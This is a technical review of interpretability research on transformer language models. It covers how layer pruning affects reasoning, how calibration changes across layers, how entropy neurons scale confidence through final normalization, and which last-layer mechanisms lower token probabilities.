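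Wang and colleagues found that the pruned models often got stuck in loops, defined as repeating the same 30-token sequence at least ten times in an output. Removing one layer from Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT raised the share of looping outputs from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. But loops can't fully explain the models' failures. With LaCo, the pruned Qwen3-8B looped no more often than the original. Yet after further training with small added matrices, the version missing one layer solved at most 27% of AIME24, compared with 60% for the reverse-order version. Fine-tuning all the weights on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the gains from longer reasoning.

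Lower confidence could be another cause. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests at a temperature of 1, where the model picks each token in proportion to its probability. If pruning lowered a good token's probability from 0.99 to 0.97, the model would pick something else three times as often, even though the good token was still the most probable. Always choosing the most probable token would remove this problem, but it didn't improve the results. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B solved 36% of AIME24 this way, compared with 45% at a temperature of 1. Pruning therefore probably changes which token is most probable at some important steps. The comparison is imperfect, because always choosing the most probable token can itself encourage repetition.

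These results undermine the claim that layers are redundant if removing them leaves the MMLU score stable. A stable score shows that the removed layers seldom change which letter ranks first on an exam question, but they could still often change at least one of the thousands of tokens in a proof. Wang and colleagues also removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn and found that almost every one mattered for AIME24. AIME24 has only 30 problems, however, so each is worth more than three percentage points, and only the larger drops are strong evidence that a layer matters.

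The ranking of layers by importance depends on the text used to compute it. When Wang and colleagues ran ShortGPT on Qwen3-8B, it ranked layers 20, 17 and 21 as the least important with a sample of books, but layers 2, 3 and 1 with competition maths problems.

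## How well confidence matches accuracy at each layer

The later layers of a model often keep the same leading answer while changing its probability. Researchers compute calibration error after every layer to test whether these changes bring the probability closer to the chance that the answer is right. On English exam questions, Joshi and colleagues found that the error rises after accuracy levels off, then falls before the output. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Final Layer* that for most other languages, the error is lowest a few layers before the output.

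### Calibration error at a single layer

Researchers run the model on a set of questions, apply the logit lens after each layer $l$, and record the prediction's confidence and whether it was right. They then compute the expected calibration error (ECE) from these records, which gives one value per layer, $\mathrm{ECE}_l$. Some studies also report the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap between accuracy and average confidence in any bin, which can be determined by a bin with few questions.

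How well confidence matches accuracy at a layer depends on which tokens we include. Suppose that on a four-option question, layer 15 gives "the" a probability of 0.30 and the letters A to D probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Over the full vocabulary, the prediction is "the" with confidence 0.30, which is wrong. If we keep only the four letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, the prediction is A with confidence 0.60.

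With the full vocabulary, early layers have an accuracy near zero, and when every prediction is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence. With probabilities renormalized over the four answer letters, accuracy starts near 25% and confidence can't fall below 0.25. A layer that has no information about the answer and spreads its probability evenly over the letters would then have an ECE near zero, so a low ECE in an early layer is hard to interpret without also knowing the accuracy.

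Renormalizing over the answer letters matters less at the output, because those letters usually hold most of the probability there. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) renormalizes this way. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) computed final-layer errors with and without this step for three models, and the large effects differed by at most about 0.05. In the middle layers, though, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter.

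Researchers also have to choose which answer to score. They can score each layer's own prediction, which shows how well calibrated the model would be if it stopped at that layer. Or they can record the probability each layer gives the model's final answer, which shows how well that probability would indicate whether the final answer is correct.

### The confidence correction phase

Joshi and colleagues scored each layer's prediction on MMLU. They define confidence over the full vocabulary in the main text, but say in an appendix that they used the probabilities of the option letters. The appendix's description fits the results better, since accuracy in early layers is near 25% rather than zero.

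In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy rises from layer 22 and levels off around layer 26. ECE and MCE keep rising until about layer 28 and then fall through the last layers. Joshi and colleagues call this fall the confidence correction phase. They found it in three other models too, all with 32 layers:

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
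|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 26 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

When accuracy is flat across layers, changes in ECE come mostly from changes in confidence. If a layer is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. For example, if three successive such layers each have an accuracy of 0.55 and their average confidences are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.60, their ECEs are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05.

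Calibration error peaks at layer 27 or 28 in every model, even though accuracy levels off anywhere between layers 17 and 27. In Llama-3-8B, the error starts to rise eight layers after accuracy stops rising. This timing is odd if overconfidence results from reaching a decision. The peak seems to depend more on distance from the output than on when the answer settled.

The evidence outside MMLU is weaker. On four other tasks, Phi-2's accuracy kept rising until about layer 28, so Joshi and colleagues couldn't separate improvements in calibration from improvements in accuracy. Calibration was noisy on tests of grammar and everyday cause and effect, and it improved steadily on film reviews, without a sharp correction. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, the model was underconfident throughout.

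### A direction that improves calibration

Joshi and colleagues then looked for something in the residual stream that could account for the correction. They took the changes made by Phi-2's last three layers, scaled each to length one and averaged them:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}(c_{29} + c_{30} + c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$. They call $\hat{c}$ the calibration direction. (An appendix says instead that they found it with linear probes, which doesn't match this formula.) To test it, they added it to the residual stream during a run, with a positive strength $\eta$:

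$$A_i' = A_i + \eta\,\hat{c}$$

Adding the direction at selected layers from 22 onward lowered ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. But when Joshi and colleagues extracted directions from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in the same way, the results were inconsistent, although all three models have a correction phase.

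The success in Phi-2 has a simpler explanation than a dedicated mechanism for confidence. Since $\hat{c}$ is an average of what the last layers add, adding it at an earlier layer gives the hidden state part of the update it would receive later anyway. The tuned lens improves early readings in a similar way, by adding an offset that is the same for every prompt.

The other explanation is normalization. Suppose we add a vector that is half as long as the hidden state, at right angles to it, and has the same effect on every answer letter's logit. The state becomes about 12% longer, so normalization shrinks the letters' logits as a temperature of 1.12 would. Many vectors could reduce overconfidence this way, and a comparison with random vectors of the same length would show whether $\hat{c}$ does anything more. Joshi and colleagues found that $\hat{c}$ is not confined to the directions that the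 unembedding maps almost to zero, so it seems to differ from the mechanism that earlier work found in the final layer.

### Better calibration before the output in other languages

Zhou and colleagues studied eight model families of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used translated MMLU questions in 15 languages and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, with eight worked examples in each prompt. At the output, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046 on English MMLU and an average of 0.231 on the other 14 languages.

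They followed the final answer back through the layers. If $\hat{y}_L$ is the model's final answer and $p_l$ the distribution at layer $l$, the confidence is

$$\mathrm{Conf}_l(x) = p_l(\hat{y}_L)$$

and they compared it with the accuracy of the final answer at every layer. For English, Llama's ECE fell steadily with depth and was lowest at the output. For many other languages, it was lowest somewhere from layer 24 onward and then rose again. Reading confidence from layer 29 instead of the output lowered ECE by more than 0.13 for German and 0.16 for Hindi, and slightly raised it for English. Aya, a model built for many languages, had its best layers from layer 26 onward. The 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B also had a clear minimum before the output, though Zhou and colleagues ran it with weights compressed to 4 bits.

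Their method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), uses these layers without retraining the model. For each language $k$, it selects the layers that are better calibrated than the output on a labelled validation set, and averages their predictions:

$$G^{(k)} = \{\, l : \mathrm{ECE}^{(k)}_l < \mathrm{ECE}^{(k)}_L \,\}, \qquad p^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|G^{(k)}|} \sum_{l \in G^{(k)}} p^{(k)}_l$$

A second step can then recalibrate the average separately for each language, either with a temperature or with isotonic regression, which fits any increasing curve from confidence to accuracy. The answer itself still comes from the final layer. On the translated MMLU questions, the results were:

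| Source of confidence | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | AUROC | Aya: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 0.143 | 0.71 | 0.176 | 0.67 |
| Average of good layers for all languages | 0.118 | 0.74 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.68 |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 0.031 | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.67 |

In the 70B model, LACE lowered ECE from 0.235 to 0.061, and to 0.028 with isotonic regression.

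Rescaling confidence within a language can lower ECE but barely changes AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 in Llama and from 0.65 to 0.79 in the 70B model, so the intermediate layers contain information about correctness that the final probability lacks. In Aya it hardly changed, so LACE seems mostly to rescale confidence there. The lowest errors partly result from recalibrating each language separately, whereas the final-layer baselines used one temperature or curve for all languages. Recalibrating the final layer separately for each language would make the comparison fairer.

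LACE requires the language of each question as input, but mislabelling the language of 20% of questions raised ECE by only 0.003 in Llama and 0.007 in Aya. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 labelled questions per language to select layers, and using 500 led to nearly the same selection.

They also tested Llama on maths problems and open questions. On the maths problems, every non-English language again had a layer before the output that was better calibrated. The largest improvement was in Bengali, where ECE fell from 0.66 at the output to 0.016 at layer 23. This result is also the least informative, because the model solved only 18% of the Bengali problems, and a layer that gave every answer a confidence of 0.18 would have an even lower ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. In English, LACE made calibration worse, raising ECE from 0.148 to 0.181.

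### How both results can hold

The results conflict most sharply for English. Joshi and colleagues saw the calibration error of Llama-3-8B rise between layers 25 and 28, while Zhou and colleagues saw it fall steadily in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Joshi and colleagues scored each layer's top answer, while Zhou and colleagues scored the model's final answer, and the two can differ greatly in early layers. If layer 10 favours A with confidence 0.9 and the final answer is B, the first method records 0.9 for A and the second records a low probability for B. But after accuracy levels off, a layer's top answer and the final answer are probably the same on most questions, so both methods record the same confidence. Scoring the final answer is therefore unlikely to hide a large peak in error at layer 28.

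Normalization might explain the missing peak. Zhou and colleagues' formula multiplies the intermediate state by the unembedding without first applying the final normalization. If their code does the same, the length of the state acts like a temperature, and the shorter states in earlier layers would give smaller logits and lower confidence.

It is also unclear how Zhou and colleagues measured confidence. They state in an appendix that the option probabilities sum to one, but they report an average confidence of 23.2% for Llama on Chinese questions. The largest of four probabilities that sum to one can't be below 25%, so this figure must have another basis, perhaps the full vocabulary. The reported ECE for Chinese, 0.419, is also too high. ECE can't exceed the average distance between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 or 0), which is 0.36 according to the same appendix. Zhou and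 colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, as it is for Llama on Chinese questions. These inconsistencies may be limited to a few languages, but the definition of confidence affects the results for every language.

The difference between English and other languages is easier to explain, because the same reduction in confidence can improve calibration in one language and worsen it in another. At the output, Llama's average confidence was 0.59 in English, where its accuracy was 0.61, and 0.34 in German, where its accuracy was 0.44. If the last layers had lowered confidence by 0.12 in both languages, confidence would have gone from 0.10 too high to 0.02 too low in English, and from 0.02 too high to 0.10 too low in German.

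This can't be the whole explanation. German's average shortfall of about 0.11 is less than half of its ECE of 0.258, so errors in opposite directions must cancel in the average. Aya is overconfident in every language, including English, so its better layers must be less confident than its output. Plotting average confidence and accuracy for each language and layer would show how much of the results a shared reduction explains.

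Zhou and colleagues suggest that training centred on English, including instruction tuning, makes the final layer's confidence a poor guide to accuracy in other languages. Instruction tuning often harms calibration. In six pairs of models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that it raised ECE by 13.1% on average, and chat formatting added another 2.7%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that calibration worsened in five of eight pairs but improved in three, including Qwen2.5-3B, where ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085.

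The most relevant comparison is *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which renormalized confidence over the answer options. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on instructions in widely used languages raised accuracy from 0.431 to 0.440 and ECE from 0.023 to 0.073 in tests across 42 languages. Confidence rose even in Yoruba, which was absent from the fine-tuning data. This makes instruction tuning a less likely explanation for the underconfidence that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama. If Zhou and colleagues measured confidence over the full vocabulary, some of that underconfidence may just be probability that went to tokens other than the four answer letters.

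*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models layer by layer. On 22,267 factual questions, wrong answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 97 in the base Mistral-7B to 1,366 in the tuned version. In both versions, the logit gap between the top two tokens stayed near zero until about layer 26 of 32 and then grew past 4. This growth doesn't contradict a confidence correction phase, because the plot includes only answers that ended with a confidence of at least 0.95 and so omits any answer whose confidence the last layers lowered substantially.

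### Confidence when the writing style changes

Singh and colleagues tested whether the correction adapts when a model makes more mistakes. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake, with the options labelled A and B in random order. On the original articles, all nine combinations of model and dataset had a correction phase, so instruction tuning doesn't remove it, at least on this English task. The models were not always well calibrated after this phase. Llama had an ECE of 0.016 on the LUN dataset but 0.173 on the harder GossipCop.

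The models were then tested on fake news that a language model had rewritten in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and on real news rewritten in the style of tabloids. Averaged over four sets of rewrites, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On the most damaging set, every model was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

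Some of the correction seems to remain on the rewritten articles, although Singh and colleagues conclude that the rewrites suppress it. For Llama on LUN, rewriting lowered average accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49 and raised ECE to 0.335. Since ECE is never smaller than average confidence minus accuracy, average confidence at the output was at most 0.82. Singh and colleagues report a confidence near 0.95 in the upper layers, so the last layers apparently still lowered it, though far too little to match the new accuracy. On the original articles, the same reasoning puts average output confidence between 0.85 and 0.89. If the model was overconfident in every bin on the rewritten articles, its average confidence there was about 0.82. Rewriting would then have lowered confidence by less than 0.07 and accuracy by 0.38. In that case, the correction would look more like a reduction suited to familiar text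 than a check on whether each answer is right.

Sensational and emotional rewrites raised ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while objective and neutral ones changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10. But GPT-3.5 wrote all of these versions, and its sensational articles may be unusually alike. They may also be unfamiliar enough to hurt the models' performance on any task. Singh and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a control task on the same articles, such as identifying their topic.

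### Is the overconfidence in the model or the lens?

Both studies that found a correction phase measured confidence with the raw logit lens, which could be miscalibrated at earlier layers and overstate confidence there. If so, the last three layers may only convert the hidden state into the form the unembedding was trained to decode, without correcting anything.

The common peak near layer 28 fits this explanation, as does the finding by Belrose and colleagues that the final layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of the layers before it. A further hint comes from image classifiers. Wang and Zhang (2024), cited by Joshi and colleagues, trained a separate classifier on each layer's states and found the middle layers better calibrated than the last ones. However, a lens that simply became more overconfident further from the output would not produce the results for Llama-3-8B, whose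 error starts to rise only at layer 25.

To separate the two explanations, we need to define overconfidence at layer 28, since the model computes a probability only at the output. We can reasonably define it as the overconfidence that remains when layer 28 has an output head as well trained as the final layer's. As a control, we would train an affine map for every layer, including the last, to predict the true next tokens of ordinary text, with each map placed before the model's normalization and unembedding. We would then freeze the maps and compute each layer's ECE on MMLU, both over the full vocabulary and over the option letters.

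Fitting the maps to MMLU answers would remove most average overconfidence at every layer, whatever its cause. Training them to match the model's final output, as the tuned lens does, would teach the layer 28 map to reproduce the confidence that later layers produce. The result would therefore be ambiguous if a tuned lens removed the peak, but if the peak survived, that would be good evidence against the lens explanation. Training on true tokens could teach the maps facts the model lacks. One check is whether an intermediate layer becomes more accurate than the last one.

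An easier first check is to fit one temperature per layer on ordinary text. *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (2022) did something similar for image networks. It trained classifiers on intermediate layers, scaled their confidence and combined their predictions, which improved accuracy and calibration. A temperature can't fix a lens that ranks the wrong tokens first, but this matters less in the layers after accuracy levels off.

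If the peak at layer 28 disappears with properly trained heads, the correction phase is mostly an effect of the lens. If layer 28 remains overconfident on MMLU and the last layer does not, the final layers improve the model's calibration.

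## How the last layers raise or lower confidence without changing the answer

The last layers contain components that change the model's confidence in its output. Researchers can measure this effect without a lens, whereas some of the overconfidence they see at intermediate layers may come from the lens itself. The best understood of these components are entropy neurons, which flatten or sharpen the whole distribution while barely changing the order of the tokens. Other components lower the probability of particular tokens. Either kind can reduce the top probability by the same amount, so telling them apart requires checking the other tokens' probabilities too.

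### How normalization can shrink every logit

Suppose a neuron in the last MLP adds a vector at right angles to every token's column in the unembedding matrix. The vector adds nothing directly to any logit, but it lengthens the hidden state, so the final normalization shrinks the rest of it.

Let $r$ be the part of the final hidden state that the unembedding can decode, and $c$ the length of the part it can't. If we leave out the mean and the learned shift in LayerNorm and fold its learned scale into the columns $w_v$, the logits for a state with $d$ entries are

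$$z_v = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{r \cdot w_v}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + c^2}}$$

Compared with a state where $c = 0$, every logit is smaller by the same factor, which acts as a temperature:

$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{c^2}{\|r\|^2}}$$

For example, suppose $r$ has length 5 and a neuron adds a vector of length 8.66 that the unembedding can't decode. The total length becomes $\sqrt{25 + 75} = 10$, so $T = 2$ and all logits halve. With the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1, this lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.63. A model that always outputs its most probable token would write the same text, but one that samples from the distribution would choose the other tokens more often.

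Small additions have little effect because the squares of the lengths add. A vector a tenth as long as $r$ gives a temperature of only 1.005, and a temperature of 1.1 requires one 46% as long. A neuron that works this way therefore needs large output weights, unless the state already has a large component in the same direction. In the example with length 10, one more unit in that direction makes the state about 9% longer, while one unit in the opposite direction makes it about 8% shorter and raises every logit. The mechanism can therefore also increase confidence when the state already has a component for the neuron to cancel.

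LayerNorm adds its learned shift $\beta$ after the division, so the shift's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest. The effect is therefore only approximately a change of temperature. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, has no shift.

### The discovery in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found such a neuron while comparing GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Training penalized large weights (weight decay), so the researchers expected neurons that still had large weights to do something important. Most of these neurons only responded to the start of the text. But one last-layer neuron, which had the 15th-largest weights in its GPT-2 Medium model, affected the logits of different tokens more evenly than any other neuron in the model and had almost no direct influence on which token came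 next.

Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at a series of values and did the same for 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. As they increased the entropy neuron's activation, the scale by which the final normalization divides rose sharply, and so did the entropy of the output, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.89) and lowers entropy as its activation rises. They found an even more pronounced pair in GPT-2 Small.

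Forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses it to express uncertainty on ordinary text. In some cases, increasing the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy. One possible geometric reason is that the hidden state already has a component pointing opposite to the neuron's output. Increasing the activation would first cancel that component, so the state would get shorter before it got longer.

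### Separating direct effects from normalization

The next study measured these neurons at their natural activations. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights and an even effect on the vocabulary. They measured evenness by the variance, across tokens, of the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ and each token's column:

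$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\mathrm{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_v\left(\frac{w_{\mathrm{out}} \cdot w_v}{\|w_{\mathrm{out}}\|\,\|w_v\|}\right)$$

When the variance is low, the neuron moves all logits by roughly the same amount, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons for closer study.

This selection makes a small direct effect likely from the start, so the real test is whether the neurons matter in some other way. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation $n_i$ with its average $\bar{n}_i$, which changes the final hidden state from $h$ to $h^{-i} = h + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_i$, where $w_i$ is the neuron's output vector. They then measured the average absolute change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ in two ways:

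$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)) - \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{-i}))\bigr|$$

$$\mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)) - \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{frozen}}(h^{-i}))\bigr|$$

The normalization recalculates its scale for the changed state when measuring the total effect (TE), but keeps the original state's scale when measuring the direct effect (DE). Thus $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ is the share of the neuron's effect that depends on the scale.

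On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some only a small fraction of it. The two measurements differ only in whether the scale can change, so this gap is good causal evidence for the mechanism.

Stolfo and colleagues also identified the directions these neurons use. They applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which splits the 768-dimensional space of hidden states into perpendicular directions and gives each a number for how strongly it affects the logits. These numbers fall to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. The model therefore has about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on its output, which they call an effective null space. The six neurons write almost entirely into it. If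 the columns of $V_0$ are the weakest directions, the fraction of a neuron's output that lies in the null space is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\|V_0^\top w_i\|}{\|w_i\|}$$

Neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest share of their effect through normalization in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B. In Llama-2 7B, setting the activations of such neurons to their average changed the output's entropy but rarely its top token.

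About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect came through the normalization scale in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama-2 7B, but only 30 to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. These figures are shares of each neuron's own effect, so they don't measure how much of a model's overall confidence the neurons control.

The unused directions are surprising because the matrix maps only 768 dimensions to more than 50,000 tokens. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly sets entries of a vector to zero during training and so favors storing information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the null space may also have other uses. Cancedda had earlier linked the same kind of directions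 to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to attend to the first token when the input contains little that is relevant to their function.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

A model can lower its average loss by being less confident, even when it is usually right. Suppose only two tokens have meaningful probability and the leading token's logit is 6 higher, which gives it a probability of 0.9975. The loss is 0.002 nats if the leading token is correct and 6.00 if it is wrong. Halving the logits changes these losses to 0.049 and 3.05. This raises the loss by 0.046 nats when the leading token is correct and lowers it by 2.95 when it is wrong, so halving reduces the average loss if the leading token is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time.

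One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama-2 7B showed the same pattern.

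But any temperature above 1 would also raise the loss on confident correct predictions and lower it on confident mistakes. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the neuron lowers confidence more when a prediction is likely to be wrong. One way to test this would be to remove the neuron's variation and apply one fixed temperature that restores the same average entropy. If the original model still had a lower loss, the neuron would be lowering confidence on the right predictions.

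The clearest evidence about when these neurons become active comes from repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on many 200-token sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half, as expected, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially.

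They then capped each neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first half. For the neuron in the "otherapy" example, this lowered the output's entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence during the repetition. The percentage is large partly because entropy was already low. On natural text with repeated sequences of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%. On the artificial sequences, capping two of the other neurons raised entropy slightly, so not all entropy neurons lower confidence.

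Another neuron was most active on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is more likely to be wrong. For example, after "Mr. Smith" appears in a text, a later "Mr." may refer to someone else.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the induction heads cause this activity by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the sequence. Doing this to a single head reduced the main neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output during repetition left the activation at about 8. Most of the neuron's response therefore depends on a general signal that the text is repeating, rather than on which token the head is copying. But adding the same average output during the first half of the sequence had little effect, so the signal must depend on other components too.

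Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which change confidence by moving the output probabilities towards or away from each token's frequency in the training text.

### Models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues made it possible to test this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) by removing LayerNorm from existing GPT-2 models. LayerNorm divides each token's activations by their standard deviation, and they replaced that standard deviation with a fixed number, the average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the models, so they replaced one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

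The models without LayerNorm worked almost as well. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.764 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.739 for the fine-tuned control. The entropy neurons were still recognizable: they had large weights, affected the vocabulary evenly and wrote mostly to the null space.

Baroni and colleagues found that replacing the activations of the top three entropy neurons with their averages caused no measurable change in the model without LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the same replacement lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the fine-tuned control.

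This result confirms the mechanism, though it follows almost directly from the formula. A neuron in the last layer can affect the output only by adding to the logits directly or by changing the normalization scale. If it adds almost nothing directly and the scale is fixed, it has almost no effect on the output.

The contrast between 3% and 0.1% is also weaker evidence than it looks. A well-calibrated model's loss is near its minimum with respect to temperature, so a small change in temperature barely affects the loss but changes entropy in proportion. Other small changes also tend to have little effect on a well-trained model's loss. The finding that top tokens seldom change in Llama-2 7B is more direct evidence that the neurons preserve the answer. The 3% figure may also understate the neurons' contribution, because replacing an activation with its average keeps any constant effect the neuron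 has on the scale.

### The overconfidence that remains

The loss of entropy neurons doesn't fully explain why the models became more confident without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm lowered average entropy by about 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53, and raised expected calibration error from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error figure as 0.0019 but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Removing the variation of the top three entropy neurons from the original model lowered entropy by only about a quarter as much.

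In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues tested whether disabling these neurons could reproduce the change. When they replaced the activations of the top three with their averages in the fine-tuned control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but its loss still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. They conclude that the overconfidence has more complex causes. The matching entropies would also fit another explanation, that the neurons account for the change in average confidence and the remaining difference in loss comes from less accurate predictions. Comparing the two models' calibration errors would help decide between these explanations.

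Fine-tuning complicates the comparison because it can change confidence even when LayerNorm is kept. In GPT-2 XL, entropy was 2.396 in the original model, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 in the fine-tuned control, so the control became more confident than the model without LayerNorm. Calibration error was 0.022 in the original and the control and 0.025 without LayerNorm. The strong overconfidence in GPT-2 Medium therefore isn't a general result of the procedure. Baroni and colleagues also report that entropy neurons behaved differently in GPT-2 XL, but the difference they describe, a rise in confidence when the neurons are disabled, also occurred in GPT-2 Medium.

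They suggest that attention and MLP sublayers throughout the network may handle uncertainty less well once their inputs vary more in size. Other components may also have relied on the final scale. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues estimated each attention head's effect on the correct token's logit in two ways, first holding the normalization scale fixed and then recalculating it after removing the head's output. The estimates differed by 49% of the average effect. Attention heads therefore also change the scale considerably, although this measurement doesn't show whether those changes improve calibration.

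Normalization also limits confidence by capping the logits. After the division, every hidden state has about the same length, so a token's logit can't exceed a ceiling set by that length and the length of the token's column. Without the division, logits have no such ceiling. On The Pile, a broad text collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median losses were close (1.09 and 1.01). The difference in averages came from three sequences containing characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the fine-tuning text. The loss on single tokens in these sequences reached into the millions.

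### Lowering particular tokens

Other mechanisms lower confidence by acting on particular tokens. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tracked the probability of the correct capital after prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", combining 15 wordings with 15 countries. In GPT-2 Small, the probability rose through the middle layers and then fell in the last layer, with or without worked examples in the prompt. An earlier study by Merullo and colleagues had described the answer as settled by that point. Lv and colleagues explain that the earlier study tracked the answer's rank, which stayed at the top while the probability fell.

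Lv and colleagues trace the fall to two parts of the last layer. Most of the layer's attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them add logits for common tokens such as "the" and the comma. When they forced these heads to attend only to the current position, the capital's probability after the attention sublayer rose from 13.4% to 31.7%.

The last MLP then lowers the probability further. Lv and colleagues approximated its output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs and the incoming hidden state, plus a fixed vector $b$. In GPT-2 Small, $b$ pointed in nearly the same direction as the frequency-weighted average of all tokens' unembedding columns (cosine similarity 0.93). The capital's probability at the output was 5.5% with no intervention and 15.5% with the earlier intervention alone. Subtracting $b$ as well raised it to 25.9%.

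Lv and colleagues call this a universal mechanism against overconfidence, but they tested their account of the MLP only in GPT-2 models. Both interventions also raised the probability of correct answers in other models, including OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B. The vector $b$ is the same for every prompt in the task, so it can only favour common tokens or disfavour capitals as a group, rather than lower "Paris" after France and "Tokyo" after Japan separately.

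Their experiments also don't show that the model would be overconfident without this mechanism. In ordinary text, "the capital of France is" often continues with words like "a" or "not", so a low probability for "Paris" may be well calibrated for next-token prediction. Raising the probability of an answer known to be correct will always look like an improvement. A better test would apply the same interventions to ordinary text and to questions the model gets wrong, and measure the loss and calibration error.

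Two other attention heads, one in each of the last two layers, lower the probability of the country's name instead. By layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the logit lens can give "France" a probability of up to about 50%. When Lv and colleagues removed the information about the country from these heads' outputs, the name lost less probability in the second-to-last layer, but the capital gained only a little. The heads' behaviour resembles copy suppression, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described in a 2023 study of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. A head that suppresses copying attends to an earlier token in the prompt that the model is starting to predict as the next token, and lowers that token's logit.

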